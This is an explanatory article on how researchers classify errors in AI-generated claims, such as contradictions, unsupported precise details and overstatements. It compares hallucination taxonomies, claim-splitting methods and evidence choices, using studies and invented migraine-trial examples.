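# Types of error in AI-generated claims: unsupported details, overstatements and contradictions

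## The ways a generated claim can fail its evidence

Large language models write fluent answers whether or not their source material supports them. Researchers call false or unsupported output *hallucination*, but they have never agreed on exactly what the term covers. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), the share of papers that define the term at all has fallen steadily since 2021. To check an answer, it is more useful to split it into single statements and compare each one with the text that should support it. A statement can fail that comparison in three main ways. It can contradict the text, add a precise detail (such as a figure or a date) that the text does not contain, or state something from the text too strongly or too broadly.

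The comparison matters most when a system answers from documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. But the model can also draw on its *parametric knowledge*, which is whatever it stored in its weights during training. The answer reads as one smooth paragraph, so a reader cannot tell which sentences came from the documents.

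### Claims, evidence and three relations

A *claim* is a single statement from a generated answer that a reader can check by itself. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, had two annotators check the claims from 100 summaries against four rules. A claim had to come from the visible text of the summary, state one proposition, make sense without the sentences around it, and assert something about the world rather than about the source. "It lasted twelve weeks" breaks the third rule because a reader needs the surrounding sentences to know what "it" refers to.

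*Evidence* is the text, video or data that someone uses to check a claim. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), human labellers counted a claim as *supported* only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names, dates, numbers and places.

Evidence E can then have three logical relations to a claim c, where ⊨ means "implies". If E ⊨ c, the claim is supported. If E ⊨ ¬c, the claim must be false if the evidence is true. If E implies neither, the claim could be true or false given the evidence. (Self-contradictory evidence would imply both c and ¬c, a case left aside here.) Fact-checking research has used these relations as labels for years. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) assembled 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first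 two labels, the annotators also recorded the sentences that justified their choice. The third label has no such sentence to record, so confirming that a detail is absent from a document requires reading the whole document.

An invented example will make the labels concrete. Suppose the evidence is this passage:

> In a trial of 120 adults, researchers found that the drug may reduce migraine days. Some patients felt sick.

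| Claim | Does the evidence imply it? | Does the evidence imply its negation? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 adults took part | Yes | No | Supported |
| 60 adults took part | No | Yes | Contradiction |
| Migraine days fell by 38% | No | No | Unverifiable specific |
| The drug reduces migraine days in all patients | No | No | Overstatement |

The *contradiction* depends on reading "60" as "exactly 60", as ordinary readers do. If it meant "at least 60", the claim would be consistent with a trial of 120 adults. An *unverifiable specific* is a precise detail, such as a number, date or name, that the evidence neither states nor rules out. An *overstatement* rests on the evidence but exaggerates its scope, certainty or strength. Here "may reduce" has become "reduces", and the adults in one trial have become all patients. The passage neither establishes nor rules out either of the last two claims,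 so a labeller has to tell them apart by checking whether the passage contains a weaker version of the claim.

### Unsupported claims that are true

If the full report of the trial gives the reduction as 38%, the third claim is true, but a reader who has only the passage cannot know that. A supported claim can also be false. If only 102 adults took part and the passage misprints the number as 120, the passage supports the false claim "120 adults took part".

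Researchers call agreement with the given source *faithfulness* and agreement with the world *factuality*. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adopts this usage but notes that some earlier work treated the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms equivalent. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), which compares the test sets for hallucination detectors, makes the same distinction and calls the third relation "undetermined". *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives an example in which a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but the reference text does not contain it.

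Whether a claim counts as supported can depend heavily on which evidence it is checked against. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval-based system on four clinical guidelines, put 222 synthetic questions to fourteen models, and told the models to attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. The quotes that Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. When the researchers searched the guideline sections the model had read for better quotes, the share rose to 85.1%, though the claims themselves had not changed. The lower figure therefore mostly measures how well the model chose its quotes, and the remaining 62.9% should not be read as an error rate.

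Labels can also mislead because their definitions vary between studies. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* uses "not supported" for claims that the evidence contradicts in some part, and "cannot tell from evidence" for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. FActScore, a method for scoring the accuracy of long answers, has only "supported" and "unsupported", as Belikova and Rykov describe it, so "60 adults took part" and "migraine days fell by 38%" would get the same label. Two studies could therefore both report that a fifth of claims are "not supported" while counting different kinds of error.

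### People and AI judges

A study's *label scheme* is the set of categories, with their definitions, that its labellers may use. The labellers may be people, but people are slow, so many studies give most of the work to an *AI judge*, a language model instructed to label claims against evidence. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares answers from Google's Gemini with the YouTube videos they cite. Three AI judges labelled 11,943 pairs of claim and video, and people labelled 203 claims. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, the judge receives only the question, one claim sentence and its quotes, and returns one of four verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. The judge sees no other documents but still has its own parametric knowledge, so it could in principle pass a claim because the claim is true rather than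 because the quotes support it.

Two measures come up constantly in this work. *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement between two labellers after subtracting what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of claims on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If most claims are supported, chance agreement is high, so two labellers who agree on 90% of claims, where chance alone would give 80%, have a kappa of only 0.5. The FEVER annotators reached 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, a related measure for larger groups of labellers. *Recall* is the share of real errors that a detector finds. A detector that flags 30 of 40 errors has a recall of 75%, however many sound claims it also flags.

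### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The best-known division of hallucinations comes from research on news summaries. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC articles, each of which opened with a one-sentence introduction by the journalist, and had four models write one-sentence summaries of the same articles. Three trained annotators compared all 2,500 introductions and summaries with their articles and marked the words that the article did not support. They classed these hallucinations as *intrinsic* if they misrepresented material from the article and *extrinsic* if they added material that the article did not contain.

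One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic hallucination because it wrongly combines a name and an office that both appear in the article. Another wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", where "Nigel" is extrinsic because the article doesn't contain that name. The "2016" that one model put before "London mayoral election" is also extrinsic, although the date is correct and appears in the journalist's introduction.

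The annotators found far more of the extrinsic kind. Depending on the model, 63.3% to 71.5% of summaries had at least one word that all three annotators marked as extrinsic, and 16.9% to 19.9% had at least one that all three marked as intrinsic. For the journalists' own sentences, the figures were 73.1% extrinsic and 7.4% intrinsic. The journalists included outside material more often than any of the models, presumably because they knew the story and had no reason to limit an introduction to what the rest of the article repeated.

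In a second round, annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google Search judged whether the models' hallucinated summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The test was strict, since a summary counted as factual only if all three annotators said so. The researchers left out the journalists' sentences because they presumed those were correct. The label "extrinsic" therefore covers both the models' additions, which were nearly all wrong, and the journalists' additions, which were presumed correct. Knowing that a detail is extrinsic is little help in judging whether it is true unless one also knows who added it and from what knowledge.

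The definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic errors soon shifted. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) credits the terms to Maynez and colleagues but defines an intrinsic error as a fact that contradicts the source and an extrinsic error as a fact that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Ji and colleagues give the same definitions a year later. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source doesn't mention, the addition is extrinsic, though Ji and colleagues stress that such additions are not always erroneous. These definitions are now the common ones, but *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) keeps the older ones, and *A comprehensive taxonomy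 of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with training data or reality.

The change in definition moves some errors between the intrinsic and extrinsic categories. Maynez and colleagues say of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" that the article does not confirm whether Khan had held the office. Unless something else in the article rules it out, the phrase is extrinsic by the later definition. "60 adults took part" arguably moves the other way, since the number 60 comes from outside the passage but the passage rules it out. So the 2020 percentages for intrinsic hallucination cannot be treated as a count of contradictions, though it is natural to read them that way now.

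### Finding a place for overstatement

Neither version of the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction has a separate category for overstatement. The claim "The drug reduces migraine days in all patients" is intrinsic under the 2020 definition because it misrepresents material from the passage, but extrinsic under the later definition because the passage does not rule it out.

In a 2021 survey by Huang, Feng and colleagues, the sample article describes a magnitude-4.8 earthquake north of the city of Lucca. The faulty summary reads "A powerful earthquake has struck central Italy", followed by a count of dead and injured. The researchers class "central" as an intrinsic error and the casualties as extrinsic, though the second label is debatable because the article mentions that there were no immediate reports of injuries. They also remark that "powerful" exaggerates the quake, but they give the exaggeration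 no category. Schemes with other origins also lack a category for overstatement. In *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, Huidrom and Belz (2023) reviewed existing error schemes and found almost complete agreement that content errors divide into omission, addition and substitution. The migraine overstatement could go under any of these, because it omits "may", adds "all", and substitutes a firm result for a tentative one.

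*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) does have a label for exaggeration, "overclaim". The survey replaces the old pair with a first division into factuality and faithfulness, and classes overclaim under factuality, as a kind of fabrication. In its example, a model asked about the environmental effects of building the Eiffel Tower answers that its construction is widely recognised as the start of the global green architecture movement. Overclaims are judged against what is generally accepted. Faithfulness has no equivalent category, so a claim that exaggerates a given passage would have to go under "context inconsistency", together with plain misreadings such as moving the source of the Nile from the Great Lakes region to a mountain range.

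Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, start from that survey's two-way division and arrive at 11 types. Seven concern faithfulness:

- doing a different task from the one requested
- breaking a requirement such as length or tone
- contradicting the input
- adding baseless information
- omitting information
- contradicting oneself
- structural incoherence

The other four concern factuality: an error in recalling a single fact, an error in combining several facts, an invented entity, and an invented statement about a real one. The claim "60 adults took part" contradicts the input, and "migraine days fell by 38%" is baseless information. Overclaim is no longer a separate type. The migraine overstatement would most likely count as baseless information too or, if the model had answered without any passage, as an error of inference, which by definition includes leaving out critical conditions.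 To train a detector, the researchers used GPT-4o to insert errors of each type into correct outputs and fine-tuned their models on about 90,000 examples. A detector trained this way may flag an exaggerated sentence, but it cannot identify the error as exaggeration because it has no such category.

Other recent schemes do have labels that cover overstatement. TofuEval, a 2024 test set of dialogue summaries that Belikova and Rykov include in their comparison, has labels for stating opinion as fact, for errors of tense or modality, and for a "nuanced meaning shift". *HalluPeer* (2026), a test set of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, uses nine broad categories from an earlier scheme, including "overgeneralization" and "hyperbole". With labels this specific, the single claim about all patients contains two errors. Dropping "may" is an error of modality, and extending the result of a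 trial of 120 adults to all patients is an overgeneralization.

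## Choosing the unit and the evidence

Before applying any of these labels, researchers have to decide how much text to label at a time and what evidence to compare it with. Either choice can change which kind of error they record, or whether they record one at all.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A sentence is often hard to label as a unit because it mixes supported and unsupported information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found this mixture in 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT. Those sentences held an average of 4.4 pieces of information each. A labeller could fail the whole sentence for one bad detail or call it "partially supported", but people tend to disagree about what partial support means. *FActScore* instead splits each biography into *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information.

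They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the list of facts and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then checked each fact against the English Wikipedia. If an answer y contains the set of facts A, and C is the chosen knowledge source, the answer's score is

f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A)

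A system's FActScore is the average over the questions it answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%.

The method works well for biographies because they consist almost entirely of checkable statements, but it works less well elsewhere. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that it leaves pronouns unresolved. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "his" refers to. A successor, SAFE, replaces the pronouns but still extracts everything, including "3.2 is a number". It also turned one remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Such trivial claims inflate the score because they almost always pass.

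VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extracting model receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace "he" with a name. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. VeriScore extracted about two claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 from its short stories. Human raters comparing the two methods' lists of claims preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

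Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, adds a check for ambiguity. It works through an answer in four steps:

1. A program splits the answer into sentences and attaches the user's question and some neighbouring sentences to each as context.
2. A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable and cuts whatever is not.
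3. The model looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy is meant and which year. If the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation, the model rewrites the sentence. Otherwise it discards the sentence, even if part of it is clear.
4. The model writes self-contained claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

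Some later methods also check the finished list. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) give the example of a sentence stating that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won a Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at "and" produces a second claim that begins with "He". A checker flags the pronoun, and a repair step replaces it with Einstein's name. The checker also looks for names, dates and numbers lost in the split, because losing even one can reverse the verdict. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model identify the relationships within a sentence before splitting it, then uses a separate prompt to check whether the resulting claims still express those relationships.

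The number of claims to label depends heavily on the extraction method. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors on the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The claims they tested included 7,420 from VeriScore, 12,406 from Claimify and 27,717 from a method called DnD. The denominator of a per-claim error rate can therefore vary almost fourfold. People also disagree about when to stop splitting a sentence. *Molecular Facts* (2024) notes that a labeller could keep "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" whole or split it into three facts about the medal, the venue and the date.

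Extractors also make mistakes. About 11% of DnD's claims did not follow from the original sentence and its context, compared with 1% of Claimify's. When a judge rejects one of these claims, the evaluation counts the extractor's error against the model that wrote the answer. The extractor in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* was 98.3% precise but found only 83.2% of the facts.

### Whole sentences, claims and marked spans

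The invented passage from earlier describes a trial of 120 adults, in which researchers found that a drug "may reduce migraine days" and some patients felt sick. A model might write, "In a trial of 120 adults, the drug may have reduced migraine days by 38%, and some patients felt sick."

| Unit | What the labeller judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | The full sentence | Not supported |
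| Claim | 120 adults took part | Supported |
| Claim | The drug may have reduced migraine days | Supported |
| Claim | The reduction may have been 38% | Unverifiable specific |
| Claim | Some patients felt sick | Supported |
| Marked span | "by 38%" | Unsupported |

Splitting works as intended here because it isolates the invented number and still gives credit for the rest. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system that answers questions about financial documents, splits answers because an unsupported figure can otherwise go unnoticed in a well-supported narrative.

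Marking spans also isolates the number, and it leaves the sentence intact, but it is hard to decide where an error begins and ends. One annotator might mark "38%" and another "reduced migraine days by 38%". Belikova and Rykov examined a test set in which several people had marked the same outputs. In 22.3% of the pairs of markings that differed, one person's spans lay inside the other's. In an example they give, the same detector prediction scores from 0.27 to a perfect 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or whole sentences.

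Splitting works less well on overstatements. Suppose the model had written, "The drug, tested on 120 adults, may reduce migraine days in all patients." This is an overstatement because the passage doesn't mention all patients. But an extractor could drop "in all patients" and return "The drug was tested on 120 adults" and "The drug may reduce migraine days". The passage supports both claims, so the answer scores 100%. Conversely, if the model correctly writes that the drug "may reduce migraine days" and the extractor drops "may", the judge will blame the answer for an overstatement that the extractor introduced. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, 2025) therefore want extractors to keep "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims.

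A careful extractor would keep "in all patients", but some sentences lose part of their meaning however one splits them. Song and colleagues give the example that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Evidence that he won and that he has this reputation would not establish that the victory solidified it. Overstatements often depend on words like "all", "may" and "solidified", which qualify facts or connect them. An invented number is easier to separate from its sentence, so studies that split answers into claims probably undercount overstatements more than invented numbers.

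Missing context can also change the verdict. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence describes a podcast about electric vehicles in which the host's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might find that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, though neither fact conflicts with the original sentence. To measure how often this happens, the researchers had a model write the fullest possible version of each claim, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and the search engine.

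An answer can mislead even when every claim in it is correct. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a generated biography of Dick Hanley that combines facts about a figure from American football and a swimmer of the same name. Wikipedia supports each fact about one man or the other, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%, but a reader would wrongly believe that the swimmer died in 1970.

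Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measured how much accuracy can fall when the parts of a claim are judged separately. They had small language models break claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each part. On claims from FEVER, the Wikipedia-based test set, the accuracy of Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. When the model then checked the extracted evidence against the full claim, accuracy rose to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and test set in which splitting had lowered accuracy, this second check recovered 53.2% of the loss. FEVER's claims are short and usually need only one passage of evidence, so there was little to gain from splitting them. The models had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger ones may lose less accuracy.

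The unit changes the error rate even when nobody makes a mistake. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) presents a set of real-world claims in which 20.3% of the whole claims are labeled false, but only 8.3% of their parts are. One false part can make a whole claim false even if the other parts are true. The study found that splitting claims into parts improved verification when each part had its own evidence and a reliable label. With coarser evidence or noisy labels, splitting made no difference or made verification worse.

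### The same claim against different evidence

Most studies check claims against the source the model received or cited, the open web, or the model's training data. The earlier claim that migraine days fell by 38% could match an early press release in the training data but contradict the published trial, if the trial reports 31%.

| Evidence | What it contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The cited passage | No figure | Unverifiable specific |
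| The published trial, found on the web | 31% | Contradiction |
| The press release in the training data | 38% | Supported |

All three labels are correct. The first means that the citation does not support the number, the second that the number is wrong, and the third that the model did not invent it.

A claim can also be true and still contradict its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives an example in which the text supplied to a model dates Google's founding to 2001, but the model answers 1998. Since 1998 is correct, a check against the web would mark the claim as supported, while a check against the supplied text would mark it as a contradiction. The paper classes it as an intrinsic hallucination. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar case, in which a summary corrects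 a news item that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as "1988".

Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination rests on three assumptions, which studies often leave unstated. The *reference world* determines what is true, the *view* determines which part of that world is relevant to the task, and the *conflict policy* determines which information takes precedence when two pieces disagree. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might call it correct. In the Google example, the claim is a contradiction if the policy favours the supplied text and supported if it favours established facts. A study that counts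 contradictions against retrieved documents alone may therefore include cases in which the model corrected an inaccurate document.

Researchers also have to decide how to classify a claim that the source doesn't mention. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that annotators had marked as not supported, and found that 43.3% conflicted with a specific sentence in Wikipedia. They classed another 23.3% as "page-level contradictions", often because Wikipedia did not mention something that it should have mentioned if it were true. For example, Perplexity listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye, but neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other. Such a claim is a contradiction only if one assumes that Wikipedia would have mentioned it if it were true; otherwise, it is unverifiable. The assumption is reasonable for a role in a notable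 film but much weaker for another claim in the same category, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated money to charities.

Searching the whole web does not remove the problem. VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and judges it from the titles and short extracts of up to ten results. Human annotators who checked 320 claims in this way found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims under the label "unsupported". They also inspected 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers, 40 of which VeriScore had marked as unsupported. The search results for those 40 did not mention part of the claim or did not connect its parts, but they did not contradict it. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no result mentioned both the era and stuffed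 tigers.

Song and colleagues conclude that with this system it is hard to tell whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination. The search probably causes some of the inconclusive results, since a page may contain a fact that its extract leaves out. Reading the full pages could move some claims to "supported" and others to "contradicted". In the sample of 320, 94% of the unsupported claims were inconclusive. A high "unsupported" rate on VeriScore is therefore a poor measure of how often a model contradicts the evidence.

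### Competing meanings of "extrinsic"

The term "extrinsic hallucination" has gained new meanings as researchers have started using training data as evidence. In their 2022 survey, Ji and colleagues adopted the definition of an extrinsic hallucination as a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and widens "intrinsic hallucination" to cover anything that the input contradicts or does not support. Under these definitions, an unsupported detail in a summary, which was the standard example of an extrinsic hallucination, is intrinsic. *HalluLens* treats a false statement that agrees with the training data as a problem of factuality rather than a hallucination.

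Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, so HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. One test generates 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and measures how many of the questions a model attempts it gets wrong. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, declined 4.1% of the questions and got 45.2% of the rest wrong. Another test asks about invented things, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, and counts how often a model describes them as real. Neither test gives the model a source text, so the older, source-based definition does not apply.

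OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different definition. A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, as when a model miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and extrinsic if it contradicts "the training data or external reality". A falsehood that the model learned from its training data is extrinsic by this definition because it contradicts reality, but it would not count under HalluLens. The difference does not affect the paper's mathematical results, which assume training data without errors.

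The source-based meaning is still in use. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes extrinsic hallucinations as assertions that go beyond the input, such as the statement that Paris has Europe's largest rainforest in a summary of an article about the city. Cossio combines the two meanings, requiring the text to be both inconsistent with the training data and neither supported nor refuted by the input. Hajji and colleagues use HalluLens's training-data definition but credit it to Ji and colleagues' survey, which defined the term by the source.

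The table applies the three main definitions to a summary of the migraine passage.

| Claim in the summary | Ji and colleagues | HalluLens | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60 adults took part" | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| "Migraine days fell by 38%", if this is true and in the training data | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Not a hallucination |
| "Migraine days fell by 38%", if this is false and conflicts with the training data | Extrinsic | Intrinsic and extrinsic | Extrinsic |

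Only the plain contradiction gets the same label in every column. The correct figure of 38% counts toward the extrinsic rate under the first definition, the intrinsic rate under the second and neither under the third.

Rates based on different definitions are not comparable, even when they have the same name. Maynez and colleagues found extrinsic hallucinations in about two-thirds of news summaries in 2020, and GPT-4o's error rate on the HalluLens questions was 45.2%. The lower number does not show progress, because the 2020 figure is a share of whole summaries and counts correct additions too, while the HalluLens figure is the share of attempted quiz questions that the model got wrong. Comparing the two generations of models would require giving them the same task and labeling their outputs under a single definition.

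## Contradictions

A claim contradicts its evidence if the two cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. Researchers differ on how strictly to interpret "cannot". On the strict definition, there is no possible world in which both sentences are true. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) thought this too narrow to be useful, so *Finding Contradictions in Text* defines two sentences as contradictory if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are contradictory only on the looser definition, because each could have sold a boat to the other.

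Contradiction is symmetric on either definition, so if the evidence rules out the claim, the claim also rules out the evidence. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested language models on contradictory pairs of mathematical sentences and found that the verdict depended on the order of the sentences for about a tenth of the pairs. Swapping the two texts is therefore an easy way to check an AI judge's consistency.

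### Six forms

Most of the examples below come from de Marneffe and colleagues or are adapted from *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025), which examined how well summaries match the source sentences that a program links to them. The claims about Romano Prodi and the order of the Ebola research are invented.

| Form | Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 | The FDA approved it in 2014 |
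| Wrong entity | Jacques Santer succeeded Jacques Delors | Santer succeeded Romano Prodi |
| Reversed relation | Santer succeeded Delors | Delors succeeded Santer |
| Lost negation | The bombers had not managed to enter the embassy | The bombers entered the embassy |
| Wrong order of events | Scientists sequenced Ebola's DNA, then identified possible vaccines | Scientists identified possible vaccines before they sequenced the DNA |
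| Fact moved to another subject | Microsoft Israel, one of the first Microsoft branches outside the USA, dates from 1989 | Microsoft dates from 1989 |

The wrong values and entities in these claims can come from the evidence. The Ebola passage mentions 2014 as the year of the outbreak, so a check that only searches the source for the claim's words would find them all.

Of the six, a moved fact is the least certain to be a contradiction. The evidence gives no founding date for Microsoft as a whole, so the claim conflicts with it only if the reader also knows that a company normally exists for some time before it opens branches abroad. Without such background knowledge, a moved fact may be unverifiable rather than contradicted.

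De Marneffe and colleagues also collected 131 contradictory pairs from news articles, Wikipedia and other texts. Mismatched numbers and dates made up the largest share, 29.0%, while differences in sentence structure, such as reversed relations, made up only 3.1%. The texts often conflicted because a death toll had risen or two parties disagreed, so the shares may be quite different in AI answers.

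### The same event at the same time

"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, had to decide whether labellers should assume that paired sentences describe the same event when building SNLI, a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs. If labellers never assume this, only universal statements can contradict each other. If they always assume it, even unrelated sentences count as contradictions, such as one about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court and another about someone eating a sandwich for lunch.

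The solution was to have people work from a photograph's existing caption and write true, possibly true and false captions for the same photograph. This mostly ensured that the captions described the same event, but it also built that assumption into the labels. In one pair, the first caption describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the second describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose "contradiction", though out of context the captions could easily describe two different cars.

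A fact-checking program cannot safely assume that a claim and the text it retrieves are about the same thing, because a search often returns text about something else. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) paired claims from fact-checking datasets with Wikipedia sentences that were probably irrelevant, and kept 1,143 pairs in which an existing model had nevertheless found support or a contradiction. On inspection, 66 were contradictions and 905 were unrelated. A model trained on five standard datasets caught 92% of the real contradictions, but only 16% of the pairs it labelled as contradictions were correctly labelled. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a much older model than today's, 37% of those labels were correct. The test used pairs that had already misled a model, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary use.

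Some pairs of claim and evidence have no correct label. One claim is that the director Sabbir Khan made his debut in 2001, and the evidence is that "he" made his directorial debut in 2009. The evidence contradicts the claim only if "he" is Khan. Chen and colleagues label such cases "ambiguous", which seems better than making the labeller guess.

Changes over time can also cause conflicts between claims. In news summaries, B and colleagues found "time-shift" errors, where a summary sentence conflicted with a linked source sentence only because the facts had changed between the periods they described. For example, a toll of 12 dead on Monday is consistent with 15 on Wednesday, but an answer that gives 12 as Wednesday's toll contradicts the source.

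### Properties with one value and properties with many

Even when two sentences are about the same person, different values conflict only if the property allows just one. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, compare Mozart's birthplace with the places he visited. "Mozart was born in Salzburg" contradicts "Mozart was born in Vienna", but he could have visited both cities. A relation R of the first kind is called *functional*, and satisfies

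R(x, y₁) and R(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

for every x. The formula assumes that different words name different values, which is often wrong. Salzburg is in Austria, so being born in one is compatible with being born in the other. "Renal failure" and "kidney failure" are the same cause of death, and a John Smith born in 1883 is presumably not the John Smith born in 1997.

Ritter and colleagues used a program to collect statements from 117 million web pages and look for relations that seemed to allow only one value but had several. In a hand-checked sample of 8,844 apparently conflicting pairs, only 110 (1.2%) were genuine contradictions. Mix-ups over names should be less common when an answer comes with its source document than they are across web pages, but the result is still a good reason not to call two statements contradictory just because their values differ.

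Adding an item to a source's list contradicts the source only if the list is complete. If a source says that a researcher's colleagues "include Ahmed and Brown", a claim that Clark is also a colleague adds a detail but doesn't contradict the source. If it says that the team's only members are Ahmed and Brown, adding Clark contradicts it. When a list is complete, a property with many values can be treated as having a single value, the whole list. Words like "including" and "such as" mark a partial list, while "only", "all" or a stated total usually marks a complete one.

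If a database field is empty, a claim about the missing information is unsupported, but it doesn't contradict the record. For example, if the "Wi-Fi" field in a restaurant's record is blank, the restaurant may have no Wi-Fi, or nobody may have filled in the form. "The restaurant has no Wi-Fi" and "The restaurant has free Wi-Fi" are therefore both unsupported. If the field contained "no", the claim that the restaurant has free Wi-Fi would contradict the record.

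### When the answer gives a different number

Contradictions and added details are easiest to confuse when a claim includes a number. A usable rule is that the number is a contradiction if the evidence gives an incompatible value for the same quantity, and an added detail if the evidence gives no value for that quantity. Two values are for the same quantity if they are the same measurement of the same thing over the same period.

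An easy case comes from the annotation guidelines of *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 87,026 claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia. The claim is "Lamb owned five sheep", and the evidence is that Lamb "owned many barnyard animals, including two hens and four sheep". The evidence gives the number of sheep, so "five" contradicts it, and the guidelines also count the claim as refuted. A claim that Lamb owned a goat would not be a contradiction, because the list of animals is partial. If the evidence had mentioned only "many barnyard animals", "five sheep" would have been an added detail.

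De Marneffe and colleagues class a harder case as a contradiction. One text refers to an explosion in Qana that killed more than 50 civilians. The other reports that an investigation into the strike "found 28 confirmed dead thus far". The label is reasonable under their looser definition, since the two texts give conflicting impressions of the same event. Under the rule it is not a contradiction, because the number confirmed dead so far can be lower than the number killed. An answer that restated the second report as "the strike killed 28 people" would contradict the first.

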